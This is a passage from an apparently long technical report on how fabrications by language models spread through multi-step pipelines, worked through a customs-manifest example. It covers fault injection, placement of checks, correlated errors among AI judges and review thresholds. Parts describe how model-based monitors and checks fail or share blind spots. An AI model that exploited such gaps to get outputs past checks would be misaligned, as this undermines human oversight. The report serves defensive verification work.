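Errors tend to occur together because a badly scanned manifest is hard for every model that reads it, and because two steps may use the same model. If all five steps went wrong on the same 1% of manifests, only 1% of runs would contain an error, but a second model would be a poor check on the first. One error can also cause others, so later steps may go wrong more often in the pipeline than in tests on clean input.

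Later steps also remove errors. *Hallucination Cascade* followed individual claims through chains of two or three models. It classed 35.2% of the transitions from one model to the next as corrections and 19.4% as false claims that became weaker. In another 21.3% a false claim stayed the same, and in 7.3% it got worse. Correcting even a modest share of errors at each step makes a large difference in long pipelines. If each step lets 80% of earlier errors through, the share of runs with an error in the final output levels off at about 5% as the number of steps grows.

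The recovery in that study may be partly due to which model wrote last. The average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 over three models, but the published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first and Llama 3 always wrote third. In other chains that ended with GPT-5.3, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, still lower than the 0.418 GPT-5.3 averaged when it wrote first. Each model also received the original question and all earlier answers, while the summary model in the manifest pipeline has no manifest to check against, so it would probably correct fewer errors.

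The assumption that every fabrication does equal harm does not hold in the manifest example, where 90 of the 100 daily fabrications go unflagged. Estimating the damage better requires following individual fabrications to the end of the pipeline.

### Planting a known fabrication

Fault injection means putting known false content into a pipeline on purpose to see where it is caught and where it ends up. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare or too dangerous to study by waiting for them in a working system, whereas planted faults are controllable and repeatable. The customs authority gets only ten flag-raising inventions a day and does not know which they are. It could plant 100 in a copy of the pipeline in an afternoon, in five stages:

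1. Choose items that the pipeline handles correctly. *From Logs to Faults* (2026), which tests systems that retrieve documents before they answer, plants faults only in questions that the system had processed without a fault. Otherwise, nobody could tell the planted fault's effects from those of an existing one.
2. Change one value at one handoff, in a form that the next step accepts. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) plants wrong values that still fit the required schema. A value that breaks the schema would test only the validator.
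3. Run the remaining steps with the change and without it, keeping all settings the same.
4. Record at each step whether the false content is still there in any form, whether a check flags it and whether the final action changes.
5. Repeat the unchanged run several times, because a model can give different answers to the same input. If 3 of 100 harmless ships reach the inspection list without any planted cargo, those three are not an effect of the test.

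The main result is the survival rate, the share of fabrications still present in the final output. Searching for the original words will underestimate it, because a later step may have reworded "200 drums of solvent" as "an unusual first shipment of chemicals". For the customs authority, it is easier to count the ships that reach the list only when the planted cargo is included.

*From Logs to Faults* notes that a pipeline may absorb a planted fault without any observable failure. Leaving those cases out of the count would make the survival rate too high.

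### An experiment with 346 altered figures

Singh and Pawar used fault injection on the financial pipeline that turned a false Boeing figure into a story about supply chains. In this pipeline, one model extracts figures, a second calculates changes, a third writes a report of 300 to 500 words and a fourth reviews it. They took 140 questions with known numerical answers and altered two or three figures for each, 346 in total, immediately after the first step. A program moved amounts up or down by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

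In the first experiment, two detectors examined the text after every step. One, GPT-4o acting as a judge, had no source documents and could only look for suspicious claims. The other was a program that compared numbers with reference values, including those in the first model's output before it was altered.

| Text examined | Judge model | Comparison with reference values | At least one of the two |
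|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of the decline in the judge's detection rate came at the first handoff, where the second model turned the figures into calculations. Singh and Pawar conclude that each transformation makes a false figure harder to detect. That is plausible, but the percentages are shares of all 346 figures, including any no longer in the text. The judge could not flag those, so some of the decline may be due to omission.

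Detection rates for other judge models on the extracted figures ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. The four additional models caught 71–98% of altered percentages but only 49–86% of altered dollar amounts. A cost that is 20% too high can look normal to a judge that doesn't have the filing to check it against. Detection rates also don't account for false alarms, so a judge that flagged almost everything would score well.

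A separate experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles, compared three versions of the pipeline. The first had no checks, the second had a final check of only the last step's output, and the third had handoff checks, which examined each output before the next step used it. Both kinds of check used the same program to compare numbers with reference values. When a handoff check found a false figure, it marked the figure and instructed the next model to correct it.

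| Result | No check | Final check | Handoff checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Altered figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Handoff checks reduced the survival of altered figures by almost three quarters, far more than chance could explain with 346 figures. Even without checks, about 39% of the altered figures disappeared, most of them when the third model condensed the analysis into a report. That step reduced the share still present from 92.2% to 65.9%.

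Rated quality was 4.44 with the final check and 3.93 with handoff checks. Singh and Pawar attribute the drop mainly to gaps in the reports. In 87 of 266 interventions, the next model removed the false figure without putting in the right one. The rater scored only internal consistency and had no reference values, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap. The ratings also seem to vary a good deal by chance, since reports with the final check scored 0.28 points higher than reports with no check, even though the final check changed nothing in them.

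### Testing the argument about placement

Singh and Pawar's comparison does not establish their claim that *when* one verifies matters more than *whether* one does. The final check only flagged figures in a finished report and could not correct them, so the 60.7% and 58.4% are in effect two measurements of the same unchecked pipeline. The handoff checks ran earlier and could also change the text.

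A fairer comparison would have let the final check hold back a faulty report or return it for correction. In the first experiment, checking against reference values after the last step still caught 67.1% of altered figures, so a final check that could block or return reports might have stopped many of them. The customs authority could likewise keep a ship off the list until someone has looked at the manifest.

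The paper also offers a formula for predicting survival. An escape probability is the share of fabrications reaching a check that the check misses. Singh and Pawar give 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% for their three handoff checks and multiply them:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

Multiplying the three rates works only if the second covers errors that the first check missed and the third covers errors that both missed. Here, all three are shares of the full 346 altered figures. Together, the checks caught 76.9% of these, so 23.1% escaped, more than twice the prediction. The first check alone caught 75.4%, so the other two added only 1.5 points because they largely caught the same errors.

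Singh and Pawar instead compare the 10.6% with the measured survival of 16.2% and attribute the difference to reformatted numbers. But a figure that escapes every check can still drop out of the report, and the next model can repeat a figure that a check has flagged. Such repetition must have been common, because the first check flagged 75.4% of the figures and 70.2% were still in the second model's text. That model therefore repeated at least 45% of all the figures despite a flag.

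After the second check, the share still present fell to 24.6%. Repeating a correction may therefore have helped, even though the second check found few new errors. No version of the pipeline had only the first check, so the experiment cannot support the paper's claim that the first check is worth more than the other two combined.

The 89.3% for the third check is misleading too. Only 24.6% of the original 346 altered figures were still in the text by then, and the check flagged 10.7% of the 346, or roughly 43% of those that remained. By the same calculation, the first check flagged 78% and the second 74%. The third check was clearly worse, but the decline is much less steep than it appears from the published escape probabilities.

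The checks also had reference values, which a live pipeline may lack. The customs authority can compare an extracted cargo with the manifest, but it has no list of correct risk levels. The main models in the experiments, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow corrections more reliably.

The altered figures were also artificial. A program that changes one total leaves its components alone, so the numbers may no longer add up. A figure invented by a model may fit its context better and be harder to catch. Singh and Pawar did not test shifts smaller than 15%, so even the error in their Boeing example, where the false figure is 12.8% too high, falls outside the tested range. The experiment is good evidence that correcting errors early can keep many of them out of a report, but its percentages should not be applied to other pipelines.

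### From a survival rate to the inspection list

Suppose the customs authority plants one flag-raising fabrication in each of 100 harmless manifests, and 60 of those ships reach the inspection list. If natural fabrications reach the list at the same rate, 6 of the 10 that occur each day will do so. The list will then have 15 ships, 9 with real prohibited cargoes and 6 (40%) there by mistake. If all 10 fabrications reached the list, the false share would be 53%. With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%, so the false share would be between 36% and 43%.

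A step that drops fabrications may also drop true details, so a low survival rate is not always a good sign. If the summary model left out four in ten chemicals, real or not, only six real cargoes might reach the list alongside the six invented ones. Half the list would then be false, and the authority would miss four prohibited cargoes a day instead of one. *Hallucination Cascade* found a milder version of this, with factual accuracy slipping from 0.789 to 0.769 as hallucination scores fell over three models. A fault-injection test should therefore also track some known true details.

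Some kinds of fabrication may also survive more often than others. For example, a summary could omit an invented quantity but keep every invented chemical. The authority would need to measure a separate survival rate for each of the kinds that matter most, using 100 planted cases of each.

### Errors in systems with several agents

Many systems are more complex than a simple chain. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four ways of organising several agents, using the same tools and computing budgets. They tested 260 configurations on tasks such as financial analysis and software engineering. They report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and a final step combined their answers, and by 4.4 when a coordinator checked the agents' work.

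These factors come from an analysis of the text in the agents' logs, so a factor of 17 does not mean 17 times as many wrong results. On average, single agents failed at 53.4% of the tasks, separate agents at 63.0% and coordinated agents at 53.7%. Separate agents failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and coordinated agents failed at almost the same rate as single agents. In the researchers' statistical model, the error factor had no clear effect on success once they accounted for other properties, such as efficiency.

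*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also warns against putting the two factors into a simple compounding model. If *n* agents each make an error with the same independent probability, the group can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. A factor of 17.2 would therefore need at least 18 agents, but Kim and colleagues tested groups of at most nine.

How much an error lowers accuracy can depend heavily on where it enters. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran three Qwen models in six arrangements on questions that require facts from several documents. They compared normal runs with runs in which they planted a factual error. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the input that all agents shared, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

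An invented cargo in the manifest pipeline is closer to the shared error, even though a single step produces it, because every later step depends on the same record. If the risk model also received the original manifest, it could detect the conflict with the summary, though it might still rely on the summary.

The arrangement with the best accuracy on clean input is not always the most robust. With one of the models, a network of agents that exchange messages answered 38% of questions correctly on clean input, but only 8% when the shared input contained an error. The accuracy of an arrangement in which agents revise their work after feedback fell only from 34% to 28%.

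Yu and colleagues also tried to predict the spread of errors from tests of individual steps. They measured how much a change in a step's input altered its output, then combined these responses in the order in which the steps ran. In a much simplified version, if the summary step passes on 80% of a change and the risk step passes on 50% of what it receives, 40% reaches the end. The full method replaces each percentage with a matrix, a table of numbers covering four kinds of error, so that one kind can turn into another:

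output change ≈ *M* × input change

Here *M* is the matrix for one step, and a second matrix describes how outputs from earlier steps combine to form a step's input. The researchers estimated both from one set of questions and tested the predictions on another. The predicted order of the test conditions, from least to most affected, correlated with the measured order at about 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. A direct estimate from the planted error to the final output, ignoring the steps in between, had an average correlation of 0.47.

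The size of each effect was harder to predict. The method's average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the direct estimate's 0.25 to 0.26. The method may help an organisation find its most vulnerable arrangement, but it can't replace a measured survival rate. The measurements also depend on a judge model, whose hallucination scores agreed only moderately with those of two stronger models (0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement).

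### Comparing results with a correct run

Fault injection covers only the errors someone thought to plant. Researchers can also have people do the whole task correctly, run the pipeline on the same material and compare the results. This is expensive, but it includes the errors the pipeline makes on its own and shows whether they change the conclusion.

Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, used data from a long-running survey of young people in England. Experienced researchers had already written and reviewed code that turned the raw answers into a clean dataset. Nixon and colleagues gave eight open-weight models 20 of the same preparation tasks, covering 102 variables such as income and ethnicity. They then ran the same simple regressions, which estimate how an outcome differs between groups, on the original clean dataset and on the datasets from the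 best and worst models that had produced usable data.

The best model, Gemma 4 31B, produced correct versions of 85.9% of the variables overall, and its data gave exactly the same results as the original in all six regressions. The worst model, Ministral 3 14B, got 52.6% of the variables right. Its code ran without warnings and the data looked normal, but some missing income values were recorded as "1" instead of "-1".

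| Estimated difference | Original data | Ministral's data |
|---|---|---|
| Income at 32, in paid work at 19 or not | −£38.6 (−64.2 to −12.2) | +£10.6 (−14.8 to 36.0) |
| Income at 32, White or Black African | £54.2 (−6.0 to 114) | £165 (106 to 224) |
| Body mass index, male or female | −0.68 (−1.02 to −0.33) | −0.66 (−1.01 to −0.31) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. In the first row, the false codes reversed the sign and hid a clear difference. In the second, they made an uncertain difference look large and well established. Ministral also made a mistake in the variable for sex, but because it rarely confused men and women, the result in the third row barely changed.

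Counting the errors would not have shown which of these mistakes mattered. The wrong income code is a processing error that may or may not count as a fabrication, but an invented number in the same place could do similar damage. The study tested only three explanatory variables in this way, so it does not show how often errors change a conclusion.

The customs authority could ask officers to process 300 manifests by hand, from the original documents to the risk levels, and compare their decisions with the pipeline's. A random 300 would contain almost no prohibited cargo, so the authority would need to add known cases. It should also have two officers each process some of the same manifests, because people can disagree about a ship's risk even when they agree on its cargo.

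### Tracing a false result to its step

After a false result appears, engineers can replay the run with one step corrected. Suppose an invented solvent has put a harmless ship on the list. Engineers replace the false record with a correct one and run the summary and risk steps again. If the ship drops off the list, the extraction error was enough to put it there. Correcting only the summary would also remove the ship, so engineers usually attribute the false result to the earliest step whose correction fixes it.

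Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *AgentHallu* to test whether models can find the responsible step. The test contains 693 agent runs with an average of 7.6 steps, and 443 of them end in a false answer. Ten annotators examined the runs, with the help of model-written solutions, to choose the responsible step. They initially agreed on whether a run was false in 98.9% of cases, but on the responsible step in only 77.9%, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

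The best of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified the step where the error began in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guesses. Tool-use errors were especially hard to locate, and the five commercial models averaged 11.6% on them. GPT-5's accuracy was 40.3% on runs of up to five steps and 23.9% on runs of eleven or more. The test leaves out many easy cases because Liu and colleagues removed runs on which four judge models all agreed, and the models date from 2025. Still, a model's answer about where an error began is a lead that needs checking, preferably by replaying the run.

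Replaying the pipeline with one step corrected can miss a fabrication when another is enough to produce the same result. If the extraction step invents a solvent and the summary step separately invents an earlier seizure, either might be enough to put the ship on the list. Correcting only one would then leave the ship there, so by this definition neither step would be responsible. Engineers would have to correct both to see the effect. They also need to replay each version several times, because the ship may drop off the list by chance.

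An earlier step may have caused the damage that is most obvious in a later step's output. In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function and tried to identify that agent from the changes in every agent's output. Choosing the agent whose output changed most identified the disabled one in 43% of cases. Subtracting the change attributable to earlier agents raised this to 77%. In a related repair test, restoring the original instructions of only the agent that the method selected raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%. The method compares each step's output with that of a healthy run, so an authority that stores only its final inspection lists could not use it.

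## Choosing and placing automatic checks

Replaying a run can show which step produced a false cargo record, but by then a crew may already have searched the ship. An automatic check is meant to stop the false record before anyone acts on it, and how well it works depends mostly on what it compares the record with.

The table below applies six kinds of check to three errors in the manifest pipeline. The extraction step may add solvent to the listed contents of a furniture shipment, or it may list solvent when the manifest reads "solvent: none". In the third error, the shipper lies by listing furniture on the manifest when the container holds solvent.

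| Check | Invented solvent | "None" misread | Shipper's lie | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the manifest | Caught | Missed | Missed | Almost none |
| Rules | Caught if it breaks a rule | Caught if it breaks a rule | Caught if it breaks a rule | Writing the rules |
| Test of support by the manifest | Probably caught | Probably caught | Missed | A model call per claim |
| Repeated samples | Caught if the answers vary | Caught if the answers vary | Missed | Several extractions instead of one |
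| Judge model without the manifest | Caught if it looks odd | Caught if it looks odd | Caught if it looks odd | A model call per record |
| Separately collected source | Caught if the source covers the cargo | Caught if the source covers the cargo | Caught if the source covers the cargo | Access, staff time, delay |

### Checks that use no model

Exact matching searches the source for the words or numbers in the output. It gives the same answer every time and doesn't rely on a model that might repeat the original error. But it needs readable text, and if a model transcribed a scanned source, such as a shipping manifest, the search will also match anything the model invented in the transcription.

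Models often reformat values, so some pipelines require a supporting quotation with each value and search the source for the quotation instead of the value. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) did this for facts about plants and animals, and a program found 90.1% of 5.4 million quotations word for word in the source. For the traits with the lowest rates, most failures came from how the database stored the text, not from the extraction. The rate depends on the model too. In *VetScore* (2026), which tests answers to veterinary questions, 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's quotations matched exactly, but only 42% of Mistral Small 4's did. Most mismatches were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases, so a strict check would have rejected a lot of genuine content. It would also have caught the more than 14% of Mistral Small 4's quotations that were made up.

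A matching quotation shows only that the words are in the source, not that they support the model's answer. A model can quote "Solvent: none" as evidence that a solvent is present, or quote a real line about one container to support a value for another.

Matching references against a register works in the same way. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a manual check of 800 of its program's verdicts on academic citations. All 400 citations the program had accepted were valid, and it was right about 392 of the 400 it had rejected. Several of the other eight were poorly indexed or were not papers at all. Another such program, in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), did worse, as 8 of 75 citations it had classed as hallucinated were real. A missing entry is therefore a reason to look further, particularly if the register is incomplete.

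A lookup also has to compare every detail. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Sixty-six were entirely invented, so a simple search would find nothing, but 27 mixed real and false details. If a summary mentions an earlier seizure, the customs authority should check that the ship, port and date all belong to the same register entry.

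Rules test whether a record is possible. For example, 200 drums of solvent weigh roughly 30 tonnes, so a program can reject them if the manifest gives a total weight of 12 tonnes. It would accept five invented drums, because their weight fits within that total. *VReAct* (2026) notes that a rule of this kind costs nothing per use and is perfectly repeatable, but misses any error it was not written to catch. Rules about format constrain very little. When people corrected 100 records in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), all of which fitted their schema by design, they changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7%).

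### Checks that rely on a model

A support test checks whether a claim follows from a source. Researchers call this relation entailment, and small models trained to detect it can estimate its probability. The usual procedure splits a text into single claims, compares each with the source and flags those that score below a threshold. Unlike exact matching, it can accept a paraphrase and detect when a word such as "none" changes the meaning.

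The threshold needs testing on local examples. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) used 145 reviewed outputs to set theirs. They also found that a model's contradiction score could change when they swapped the two texts, although the order should not matter. Larger models make mistakes too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLMs classify 1,000 pairs of short texts by whether one text supported the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their answers differed from the majority answer of 100 people in 28% to 36% of cases. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so the models should do better on a plain cargo list.

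A summary can mislead even when a check correctly finds that its claims are supported. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, distinguishes support for a claim from the omission of other evidence. For example, a summary may say that officers once seized goods from a ship, which the port records fully support, but leave out a court's later finding that the seizure was a mistake.

A source can also support a false claim. If the shipper lied, the manifest supports the false entry. Likewise, a program that compares the summary with the extracted record will find support for the invented drums, because the record contains them. The summary would pass at every later step, so a support test has to check against the manifest.

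When there is no source to check an answer against, a program can run the same model several times and compare the answers. Cao and Dou cite SelfCheckGPT, a well-known version of this method from 2023, which assumes that facts a model knows stay fairly constant while invented details vary. A model asked for a stranger's birthday, for example, will often give different dates. But a smudged word on a manifest may mislead the model in the same way each time. If the model misreads the word as "solvent" nine times out of ten, five runs will all agree on "solvent" 59% of the time. Five runs also take five times as much computation as one, and in a comparison of verification methods in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), repeated querying used the most text.

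A judge model that can see the manifest is in effect doing a support test. Without the manifest, it can only look for records that seem odd, and it may make the same error as the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used some models' answers to mark the answers of others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever it matched their own. They especially overrated models from their own provider.

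The software around the judge needs a rule for missing verdicts. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) counts an unreadable verdict from its model checker as "no flag", because a monitor that returned nothing would also raise no flag. For a step that sends out a crew, treating a missing verdict as a failed check would be safer.

Only evidence collected separately from the manifest can be expected to reveal a shipper's lie. The port may have weighed or X-rayed the container, or the exporting country may hold its own declaration. Such evidence can also expose details the model invented, if it covers that cargo. However, obtaining it for 10,000 manifests a day is slow and expensive, and two databases may agree only because their entries were copied from the same form.

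### Why a second model is not a second witness

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of fabrications. If their failures are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of fabrications get past both. If they fail on the same items, 20% get past both, and the second check adds nothing. With 100 fabrications a day, 4 would stay in the records in the first case and 20 in the second.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If *q* is the share that each check misses and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), then

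share missed by both = *q*² + ρ · *q*(1 − *q*)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations among models choosing the better of two answers. Its frontier judges, the most capable commercial models, included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The table applies the paper's correlations to the two checks that each miss 20%.

| Pair of checks | Error correlation | Missed by both |
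|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 4% |
| A frontier model and a small open model | 0.07 | 5% |
| Two frontier models from different providers | 0.42 | 11% |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 13% |
| Identical failures | 1 | 20% |

The correlations show that using a second model from another company offers limited protection, though they might be different for invented cargoes. The GPT, Claude and Grok judges were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Frontier models from different providers were about as closely correlated as three Gemini models with one another.

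Adding more judges has a similarly disappointing effect. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by giving each of five small open models two different prompts. The judges' average correlation was 0.206, so together they carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Kohli's nine models came from seven families but were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap from independence.

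Models often fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, and the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A few questions were flawed or depended on a document the models did not have, which would push models towards the same mistake.

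The majority vote of those 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a pipeline has no way to identify which answer is right.

Mixing strong and weak models can make their errors more independent, but this is of little use if the weak models make too many errors. Hossain and colleagues raised the equivalent number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five small open models to six frontier ones. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

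A check that works differently is more promising than another model. In Singh and Pawar's experiment with altered financial figures, a judge model missed 28.0% of the figures in the first model's text, and a program that compared numbers with reference values missed 8.1%. Both missed 2.3% of the figures, the rate expected if their failures were independent. In the final report, both missed 23.7%, compared with about 16% expected under independence. Part of that excess must come from figures that had dropped out of the report, which neither could flag.

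A different kind of check may be too expensive to use on every case. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that the value of such a check depends on where it could change the verdict, and cites a system that calls a logic-checking program only when five models split three to two. This saves money but misses unanimous mistakes, so an authority using this method would also need to run the check on a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

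### Where to put the checks

A check that runs after an action can't prevent harm from that action. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks on a finished run from checks before or during it. Finished runs are still worth checking to find recurring faults.

Within a run, the map of the pipeline suggests four places for a check:

- **Before a step that makes a claim harder to verify.** A program can search a manifest for "200 drums", but not for "an unusually large first shipment". Singh and Pawar's handoff checks removed most altered figures, though the design of their experiment exaggerates the advantage of checking early.
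- **Before the pipeline merges sources.** Afterwards, someone has to work out which document a claim came from before they can check it.
- **Before anything enters a shared record.** Later searches may copy a stored invention into new summaries, and correcting the original entry will not correct the copies.
- **Before an irreversible action.** As *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues, an organisation can recover from wrongly refusing a valid action, but not from carrying out an irreversible one by mistake.

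In the manifest pipeline, a single check between the extraction and summary steps covers the first three places, as long as the software stores the record only after the check. The fourth needs a check of the inspection list against the original manifest, because the summary and risk steps can add their own fabrications.

Checking every handoff may not be worthwhile if the checks use a model. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a simplified mathematical model in which each step has a fixed budget for the summary, the next model's work, the check and one retry. Money spent on checking can't be spent on the work, so a check is worthwhile only if it prevents more failures than spending less on the work causes. A text search uses almost none of this budget, so it can run at every handoff.

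Automatic retries can weaken a check. Suppose the check misses 20% of invented answers, and the model generates a new invented answer each time the software rejects one. Over three attempts, the chance that an invented answer passes is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. *VReAct* limits the number of rejections. Once the limit is reached, the system gives no answer and reports which stage failed. For a manifest, the software could leave the field blank and send the record to an officer.

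### Passing the evidence along

Pipelines can also avoid losing information at handoffs by passing typed fields, each of which accepts only one kind of value, such as a date or a number of litres. Instead of a sentence about 200 drums, the extraction step could pass on a product, a number, a unit, the manifest's reference number, the line on the page and the exact words on that line. If the manifest lists only furniture, the model would have to invent a quotation for a solvent, and checking for an exact match in the manifest would catch it at any later step.

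*StrokeGuard* (2026), a system for assessing possible strokes before a patient reaches hospital, passes on each finding with the type of evidence, its source, its quality and the reason for using any substitute evidence. A clinician can therefore tell an abnormality seen on video from one based on text after the video failed. Fixed rules combine the findings, and no model rewrites them.

Cao and Dou tested how much such information helps. They took claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted and passed each one through five small models in turn. In one version, each model received only the previous model's text. In the other, each model also received the claim's source, evidence, history and a label showing whether the evidence supported it.

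| Result after five steps | Text only | With provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Claims unchanged in meaning, same model throughout | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Claims unchanged in meaning, five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |

The gains are large, but the two versions also differed in format. Models with provenance entered the claim in a field, while those without it wrote a summary. Models may copy more readily into a field, and the study did not test the parts of the provenance version separately. The labels were also less reliable than the claims. In the chain of different models, one step (Mistral 7B) kept all the provenance information intact in only 64.6% of its outputs. It would be safer to have ordinary software carry the source and the quotation around the model, so that the model cannot alter them.

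Cao and Dou's method preserves claims but, as they state, does not verify them. All the claims they used lacked support, so "unchanged" means that an unsupported claim reached the end intact. This helps because the next reader can see that the claim has no support and can block it.

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VERIMAP, a design that combines typed handoffs with checks. A planning model divides a task into parts, names each output and writes a test for it, either as code or as an instruction to a judge model. If an output fails its test three times, the planner makes a new plan.

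With GPT-4.1 as the planner, VERIMAP solved 40.5% of a set of hard programming tasks, while a similar system with a general-purpose judge solved 28.4%. On questions that required searching several articles, they scored almost the same (78.2% and 77.6%). With OpenAI's o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VERIMAP did clearly worse than the other system on these questions (55.8% against 65.8% with o3, and 64.6% against 79.0% with Claude Sonnet 4). The GPT-4.1 version had about 14 code tests for each programming task, but on average only one for every four article questions. Code can test whether a program runs, but it is much harder to write code that tests whether an answer follows from an article. Extracting cargo details falls in between, since code can compare a number with a manifest but may not be able to check a vague description.

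CaveAgent, by Ran, Wan and colleagues (2026), avoids retyping altogether. The data stay in a running program, and the model writes code that refers to them by name. In the manifest pipeline, the summary model would refer to the quantity field and let the program multiply it by 200 litres, so it could not miscopy 200 drums as 2,000. If an earlier model had invented a solvent, however, that error would be passed on unchanged. CaveAgent did better than ordinary tool use in 11 of 12 benchmark settings, but Ran and colleagues show handoffs between agents only in case studies.

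Where text summaries are unavoidable, each one should be written from the original record. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models on passing along rules they had worked out. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and that loss disappeared when the models wrote each summary from the record. The customs authority has kept its manifests, so it can do the same, though the models would have more to read each time.

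### The effect on the inspection list

In the authority's test, 60% of planted fabrications reached the inspection list. At that rate, the authority would expect 9 genuine entries and 6 false ones a day. Suppose it adds a check that catches 75% of false entries and rejects 2% of genuine ones. The list would then have about 8.8 genuine entries and 1.5 false ones a day, reducing the false share from 40% to about 15%. Crews would make 4.5 fewer pointless searches a day, but the authority would miss about one more prohibited cargo every five or six days.

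The same check could run straight after the extraction step. If its error rates didn't change, the list would look the same, but only about 23 of the 90 fabrications that raise no flag would enter the records each day. The check would also reject 2% of the 9,900 clean records, or 198 a day. Officers would have to reread the manifests for these and for the 75 fabrications it caught. At two minutes each, the 273 manifests would take about nine hours. An exact match or another check with very few false alarms would work better after extraction. A slower check is practical on the list, which has only 15 entries.

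A second check on the list with the same error rates could reduce the false share to about 4% if it failed independently of the first. If it missed the same fabrications, the share would stay at about 15%. To find out which case is closer, the authority can plant 100 fabrications and count how many get past both checks. About 6 would get through if the checks failed independently, and 25 if they missed the same ones.

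## Deciding which outputs may trigger action without review

If the customs authority ran one automatic check on its inspection list, it would send crews to about ten ships a day, and about 15% of the entries would still be false. An officer could review each entry first, but that would cost money and delay the ships. Whether the review is worth it depends mainly on how much harm a false entry does once someone acts on it.

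### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that an output is fabricated and *L* the loss from acting on a fabricated one. A reviewer who catches a share *r* of fabrications prevents an average loss of *p* × *r* × *L* per output. If each review costs *c*, it pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Dividing by *r* × *L* gives the action threshold, the estimated risk of fabrication above which someone must review an output before anything acts on it:

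action threshold = *c* / (*r* × *L*)

The table uses *p* = 0.15, a reviewer who catches 80% of fabrications and a cost of $100 per review. The 80% is an assumption, and hurried reviewers may catch far fewer.

| Action | Loss if the entry is false | Average loss that review prevents | Action threshold | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | $200 | $24 | 62.5% | No |
| Port inspection | $2,000 | $240 | 6.25% | Yes |
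| Armed boarding | $100 million or more | $12 million or more | 0.000125% or less | Yes |

The figure for the boarding is arbitrary, but a more accurate one would hardly change the conclusion. To show that fabrications are rarer than 0.000125%, the military would have to check about 2.4 million outputs and find no fabrications, and it will never have that many boarding recommendations. A boarding therefore needs review however low the measured fabrication rate is.

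*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives a similar rule but assumes that reviewed records also contain errors, at a fixed rate. If reviewers leave or introduce errors in 2% of records, reviewing a set with a 1% error rate will make it worse, however large *L* is.

Review also delays the action, and reviewers sometimes reject true outputs. With *d* for the cost of delay, *f* for the share of true outputs that reviewers reject and *G* for the loss from each such rejection, review pays when

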